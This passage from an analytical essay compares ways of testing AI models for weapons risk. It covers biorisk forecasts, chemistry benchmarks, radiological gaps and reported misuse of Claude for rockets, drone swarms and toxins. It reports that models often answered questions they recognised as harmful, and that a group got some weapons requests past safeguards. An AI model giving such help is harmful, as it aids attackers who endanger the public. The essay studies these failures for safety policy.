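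A larger panel answered a similar question in 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again, assuming that AI had reached various abilities by early 2026. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

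The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year with no assumption about AI. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The generalists' answers were similar. The institute's intervals around these medians show how precisely it estimated them, but are a poor guide to how much individual experts disagreed. Righetti's reviewers give a better idea of how unsure informed people are, because their estimates for the case with the AI spanned a factor of 33.

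Oddly, a high score on a written test raised the forecast slightly more than a demonstration that half the public could make a virus. The difference could be noise, and experts may also have reasoned that a model with such a score could do many other things. But judging by these answers, the panel does not seem to have worked through the chain of steps very precisely.

The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had met the virology condition by April 2025, though most participants had not expected this until after 2030. Taken literally, the forecast implied that the median expert's risk estimate should rise fivefold at once. Yet o3 was one of the models that Hong and colleagues gave to novices that summer, and the novices with models did no better on the main measure than those without. The panel had estimated the probability of mass death from a benchmark score without that evidence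 about the steps between. The forecast could still be right, since trained people may gain more from a model than novices do, and models in 2028 will be far better than o3.

### Thresholds that use only what trials can measure

These gaps are the best argument for stating thresholds weapon type by weapon type. A trial can check whether a model enables a given additional share of novices to complete a given kind of laboratory work, though it may need more participants than any trial so far, but it cannot check the other inputs to an estimate of yearly risk. If Righetti's figures for how many people would try are ten times too high, his estimate of 12,000 extra deaths should be 1,200, and better testing would not reveal the mistake.

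The estimates also cover only one threat within one weapon type. Righetti notes that anthrax and state weapons programmes would need separate analysis. His 20% chance that an attack becomes an epidemic has no equivalent for a radiological attack, because contamination does not reproduce.

But supporters of risk thresholds point out that setting a laboratory threshold requires the same kind of judgement. A developer can't decide whether to act when an additional 2% of novices succeed or an additional 10% without some belief about how many attacks and deaths would follow. Righetti's model at least makes that belief explicit.

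People who favour limits based on severity can therefore reply that expert forecasts are usable now, if developers state how uncertain the forecasts are. Even a poor estimate is enough for some decisions. Righetti's central figures imply that an unprotected AI system with the abilities he describes would add about 900 in 100,000 to the yearly probability of an epidemic. If a government set a limit of 1 in 100,000, the system would exceed it even if his estimate were a hundred times too high.

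Forecasts can also help a developer compare safeguards. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the median expert thought the 1.25% risk would fall to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Developers can still use these figures to judge whether the measures are worthwhile if the experts misjudged how often people try to start epidemics, as long as the error affects both figures equally.

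Forecasters can compare the risks from different weapon types, which is impossible with a virology score and a chemistry score. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 forecasters estimated the risks of catastrophe and extinction from several causes. Both the experts and the superforecasters judged biological risk less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause either. This seems at odds with developers' habit of testing biology first, although the forecasters were judging total risk, not the amount a model might add. The organisers moved a question about engineered pathogens from the main tournament to a separate survey because they feared spreading dangerous information.

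The forecasters' record is the main reason for caution. Most of the 2025 panel expected AI to take at least five years longer than it did to match the virologists. Before Hong and colleagues' trial, a group of experts and superforecasters predicted that 27% of novices with models would complete the core sequence, but 5.2% did. The first group underestimated progress on a written test, and the second greatly overestimated how well novices with models would do in the laboratory, so adjusting all forecasts in one direction would not correct both errors.

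This does less damage to a forecast that people can revise. Righetti published his model as an online calculator in which anyone can change the inputs. An intelligence agency that knows more than he does about how many people want to start an epidemic could replace his figure with its own, and researchers could replace his 11% with the result of a new laboratory trial.

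## What testing by weapon type misses

The arguments for testing by weapon type would justify separate tests for each of the four types, and sometimes several for one type. But developers test biology in depth and chemistry much less, and they publish very little about radiological and nuclear weapons. Apart from cyberattacks, they have rarely tested for other ways of killing many people. Some of these gaps come from judgements about severity and some from secrecy. Others seem to exist because biologists built their tests first.

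### Chemistry inside "chem-bio"

Researchers often treat "chem-bio" as a single field. In August 2026 a chemist who works on AI evaluations objected to this on an online forum, after finding that people who heard about tests for chemical safety assumed they were for biological safety. The chemist agreed that the two sciences share many laboratory methods and that their evaluators can share software and infrastructure, but worried about what happens when most of the people designing "chem-bio" tests come from biology.

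Chemicals don't reproduce, so an attacker may have to scale up from milligrams in a laboratory to an industrial quantity, and a test built around pathogens may not include that step. The chemist listed synthesis, scale-up, optimisation, troubleshooting and deployment as abilities that evaluators might miss if they treat chemistry as a branch of biology.

The chemist also doubted that asking a model about 500 dangerous chemicals would reveal much, because the danger can change completely with the starting materials, the scale, the formulation and how people are exposed to the substance. The chemist wanted evaluators to test what a model enables somebody to do, which is the bottleneck argument applied within one weapon type.

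A commenter replied that people focus on biology because a pathogen could, in the worst case, cause a global pandemic, and the commenter knew of no way to do comparable harm with chemicals. The chemist conceded that chemical threats don't spread through a population, but said the argument didn't depend on chemicals being as harmful as a pandemic. Some compounds that are manageable in a laboratory could have very different consequences if somebody produced or used them on a much larger scale, and tests designed for biology might not detect a model's help with that.

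The commenter's point is a good reason to spend more on biology, but not to substitute biological tests for chemical ones. A developer that cares half as much about chemistry can run half as many chemical tests, but it still has to run some. The ranking can also reverse if the severity floor is low enough, as in the invented example. Another commenter was mainly worried about targeted poisonings, which would probably fall below even California's floor. A developer that organised its work strictly by severity would have no reason to test for them.

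### Would a chemical quiz be enough?

In *Mind the Chemical Gap*, the blogger osint4cbrne argues that biology tests can stand in for chemistry tests only while AI models' ability in the two fields grows at the same rate.

AI models have become better at chemistry. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduces MedChemBench, a set of 99 problems from published drug research. GPT-5.6 Sol earned 58.2% of the available credit, GPT-6.1 Sol earned 82.0%, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5%. OpenAI gave the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2 models the same High rating for biological and chemical risk, so the rating didn't reflect this improvement. The scores show that chemistry needs its own measurements, but not that the rating was wrong, because MedChemBench tests choosing promising drugs and predicting their properties, not making weapons.

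A multiple-choice test would not settle the matter, however. The blogger cites a 2025 risk analysis that set its warning threshold for chemical risk at 43.3%, the score of human experts on WMDP-Chem. Beam and Amazon's two Nova models all scored above 60% on this public test, so they would have crossed the threshold. Yet when Amazon compared written plans, the chemistry was no better in those people made with its model than in those they made with a search engine. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* also cautions that WMDP-Chem does not assess whether a model would give hazardous help in a conversation.

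The same blogger points to a different omission. Existing chemical tests measure whether a model knows, reasons about or refuses to discuss dangerous chemistry, but none measures whether it could help an inspector use trade records and satellite images to find a hidden weapons programme. That ability affects total risk, because a model that helps defenders catch attackers makes a successful attack less likely. The blogger is highly confident that evaluators measure chemical risk less well than biological risk, but only moderately confident that a detection test is the right remedy.

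### DualChem

The chemistry benchmark DualChem, released in October 2026, addresses part of the complaint. Scale AI, a company that sells data and evaluation services, built it with the US government's AI evaluation centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), originally called the AI Safety Institute. According to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026), chemists, most with advanced degrees, wrote the 600 questions, and PhD-level experts reviewed them. Government specialists helped decide which areas to cover. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, so that either a legitimate researcher or somebody planning harm might ask them.

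Scale asked officials where in national security to begin, and they chose chemistry, according to Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. He added that the company could build similar tests "over and over again" in any domain the government cared about. Scale would presumably be paid for that work, but if he is right, chemistry could have had such a test earlier, and the delay reflects priorities more than technical difficulty.

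Scale tested more than 30 models on DualChem. They averaged about 50%, and the best reached about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% without a model and about 48% with one. The graduates' scores are useful evidence because Gupta and colleagues excluded chemistry graduates from their chemical planning exercise. But the two studies may not measure the same thing. FedScoop describes uplift in Scale's study as help beyond what a person already knows, whereas Gupta and colleagues compared the model with a search engine. If Scale's participants had no search engine, using one might have produced some of the 16-point gain.

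Scale also asked models to rate the severity of dual-use scenarios, in which the same help could serve research or harm. The models' ratings matched human experts' ratings only weakly and varied a great deal between cases. Models often recognised that a question had a harmful use and answered it anyway. Sehwag told FedScoop that she would have expected models to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship.

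Severity in DualChem is an expert's view of how harmful a scenario is, not a number of deaths. Even so, the result is a warning for anyone hoping to sort a very large set of test questions by severity automatically. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous scientific help in twelve disciplines, addresses a similar problem. Its developers argue that automated graders lack scientific expertise and judge answers by superficial features of wording. They built a grader that looks up information as it works and report that it agreed with experts more closely than the alternatives did. If that holds up, software could do more of the sorting, but developers would still need experts to check it.

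DualChem leaves two of the chemist's concerns open. Scale lists molecular design, synthesis, purification, validation and information management among the areas covered, but not scale-up or dispersal, which are two of the main obstacles to a chemical attack. The test also overlaps with biology, although it is meant to cover chemical weapons. When FedScoop asked for an example question, Sehwag suggested one about how to synthesise a protein, which many biologists would consider part of their own field.

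Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them. That makes a high score more believable than one on WMDP-Chem, whose questions are public, but it also stops outside chemists from checking the answer key.

### Radiological and nuclear weapons

Much less is public about testing for radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI no longer tests for them regularly, Reflection doesn't list them as risks, and Anthropic's announcement of its nuclear classifier included no findings about what Claude knew. STREAM, a standard that researchers proposed in 2025 for reporting tests of dangerous abilities, initially covered only chemical and biological benchmarks, so a developer could follow it completely and publish nothing about radiological or nuclear weapons.

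Gupta and colleagues found material uplift only for radiological weapons, and there is almost nothing to compare that result with. Until somebody repeats the study, evaluators can't tell whether the result reflects a real danger that developers have been neglecting or something unusual about Amazon's scenario or participants.

Secrecy is a good explanation for the lack of nuclear results but a poor one for the lack of radiological results, because the main obstacle to a radiological weapon is obtaining a radioactive source, and the graders in Amazon's study did not need to discuss weapon design. Low severity is a better explanation, and it justifies OpenAI's decision under the high severity threshold of its Preparedness Framework. The decision is harder to defend under the company's Frontier Governance Framework, because a radiological attack on a city centre might cost $1 billion.

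### Conventional weapons

The evidence that people use AI for weapons outside the four types comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes six cases involving conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four, people used Claude to develop weapons or related software. In the other two, they used it to buy goods with military uses or to collect intelligence on a foreign weapon.

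In the Yemeni case, a group was working on a guided rocket and two missile programmes. It used several copies of Claude in place of human software engineers, with one writing code and another reviewing it. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic's safeguards had blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

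A team in Russia used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. A small language model on board each drone would be able to choose targets, including people, and order the detonation without human approval. The team had tested the swarm in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards.

The bottleneck argument applies to these cases as well as it does to biology. The people involved already had hardware and expertise but too few skilled engineers to write the software. A model that writes good code helps with that step. A developer that tested only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would have had no warning of this.

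Anthropic has since built such tests and describes them in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026). In one, a model writes software that steers a simulated drone towards a vehicle, then improves it after each attempt. In the easiest setting, with a parked and brightly coloured car, Claude Opus 5 hit the target on 80% of launches and Sonnet 5 on 5%. Opus 5's hit rate over all nine settings was 20%, and no model could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, evasive or surrounded by decoys. Anthropic acknowledges that simulation cannot replace hardware tests, and that materials and manufacturing remain obstacles.

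Toxins are on the list, but safeguards still may not block work on them. Anthropic's misuse cases include two researchers who used Claude to study or redesign toxins, mostly with stated medical aims. The company doesn't claim that they intended harm. Its biological classifier let most of the work through "by design", because it is meant to stop novices from getting help with known weapons that could be catastrophic. New toxins are neither known weapons nor contagious. A broader filter would have blocked a lot of legitimate drug research, so Anthropic concluded that it should offer its most powerful biological abilities only to users it has vetted.

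### Skills that serve every attack

Several of the skills Anthropic found people using are not specific to any one weapon. The Russian buyer in one of the procurement cases had Claude find suppliers and draft tenders. Anthropic says such activity is hard to detect because each request looks ordinary. Someone seeking a radioactive source or a chemical precursor would need the same kind of help.

Finding people is another skill shared across weapon types. Anthropic asked models to work out where a photograph was taken from the image alone. Claude Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 km, compared with 181 km for Opus 5. The best human players of a similar game had a median error of 151 km, but on different pictures. On the drone test, Opus 5 did better than both Mythos models. One general test of "attack skills" would therefore hide differences between tasks, just as an average over four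 weapon types does.

Separate thresholds can also miss a skill that raises the risk from several weapon types at once. In the invented example of the two-axis scheme, better planning that made every attack 1.6 times as likely to succeed would add 0.6 in 10,000 to the chemical risk and 1.2 in 10,000 to the biological risk. Each increase is within the 1.5 in 10,000 allowed for its weapon type, but their total of 1.8 in 10,000 would exceed a single limit of that size.

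Attacks that combine different means are even harder for separate teams to assess. Suppose a model helped attackers disrupt the emergency response to a chemical attack. The disruption could make each successful attack deadlier and so use up the whole chemical allowance. But the chemistry testers would see no improvement in the attackers' chemistry, and the cybersecurity testers might see only a minor disruption.

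Anthropic's closest real case is a user linked to Iran who had Claude track US naval ships from public data and catalogue known software flaws in shipboard equipment. The company did not report an attack. The case shows that one user may want help in two fields at once, but it is weak evidence about mass-casualty attacks, which may need far more.

### What a severity floor would catch

Supporters of severity can fairly say that their approach can, in principle, handle combined attacks, because it counts deaths whatever their cause. Whether it would include the other cases depends on how high the floor is. The judgements below are rough and treat each case as a single event.

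| Route to harm | One of the four weapon types? | Floor of more than 50 dead or seriously injured | Floor of thousands dead or gravely injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | Yes | Usually excluded | Excluded |
| Guided rocket with a conventional warhead | No | Could be included | Very unlikely |
| Autonomous drone swarm | No | Could be included | Unlikely |
| New toxin that does not spread | Yes | Could be included | Depends on quantity and dispersal |
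| Help with buying goods | No | Depends on what the buyer makes | Depends on what the buyer makes |
| Chemical attack combined with a cyberattack | In part | Included if enough people are hurt | Included if enough people are hurt |

A high floor would therefore do little to address conventional weapons. Under OpenAI's floor, a developer would still spend most of its effort on pandemics and nuclear weapons, and could reasonably ignore the Yemeni rocket. The rocket might meet California's figure, but the state's law does not include help with conventional weapons among the routes it lists. The drone swarm comes closer to being covered, since the law includes models that commit serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. But a small model on the drone, not Claude, would choose the targets.

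How a threshold measures harm matters as well as how high it is set. Anthropic points out that most modern conflict involves conventional weapons, and a limit on single large events would ignore a long series of small drone strikes. Google's limit on expected harm could cover those strikes if its framework applied to conventional weapons. But a count of expected deaths doesn't distinguish an aggressor's rocket from one that a country fires in its own defence. A severity threshold therefore can't settle which wars a model may help with, and the developer would have to decide that separately.

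### The advantage of a list

The best defence of organising tests by weapon type is that outsiders can check them. A regulator can ask for a developer's biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear tests and see which are missing. It can't check a promise to look for "anything severe" in the same way, because there is always another scenario to examine. Stelling and colleagues gave companies low scores for their commitments to find unknown risks. Carelessness may explain those scores, but it is also hard to write a commitment when nobody can say what would fulfil it.

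A list of weapon types also lets people see when testers neglect one of them. Because the policies name chemistry and the tests barely cover it, the chemist could complain that evaluators were treating it as a part of biology. Nobody could accuse a developer of breaking its policy on guided rockets if it had no such policy.

This defence is strongest where the floor is low. Very few things can kill thousands of people at once, so a developer with a high floor could list nearly all the known ones. Far more things can kill 50, and a search for all of them would never end, so developers with low floors most need a fixed list. But a list of four weapon types also leaves out the most when the floor is low.

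Anthropic's work on conventional weapons suggests that a company can add to its list of weapon types by responding to observed misuse, without an endless search for new threats. After finding people misusing Claude, the company added filters for explosives and weapons development and published tests for the abilities involved. However, a company can only observe its own service. Kimi K3, one of the models in Anthropic's drone tests, is open-weight, so people can run it on their own computers, where no developer monitors its use. Monitoring is also least useful for the rarest and worst attacks, since there may be no earlier attempts to learn from.

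Severity is useful for deciding which candidate categories to add and which to drop. When OpenAI removed persuasion from its categories and stopped regular testing for nuclear and radiological weapons, it published its reasons, so critics can dispute them. They can't do that when a company leaves out conventional weapons because it never considered them.
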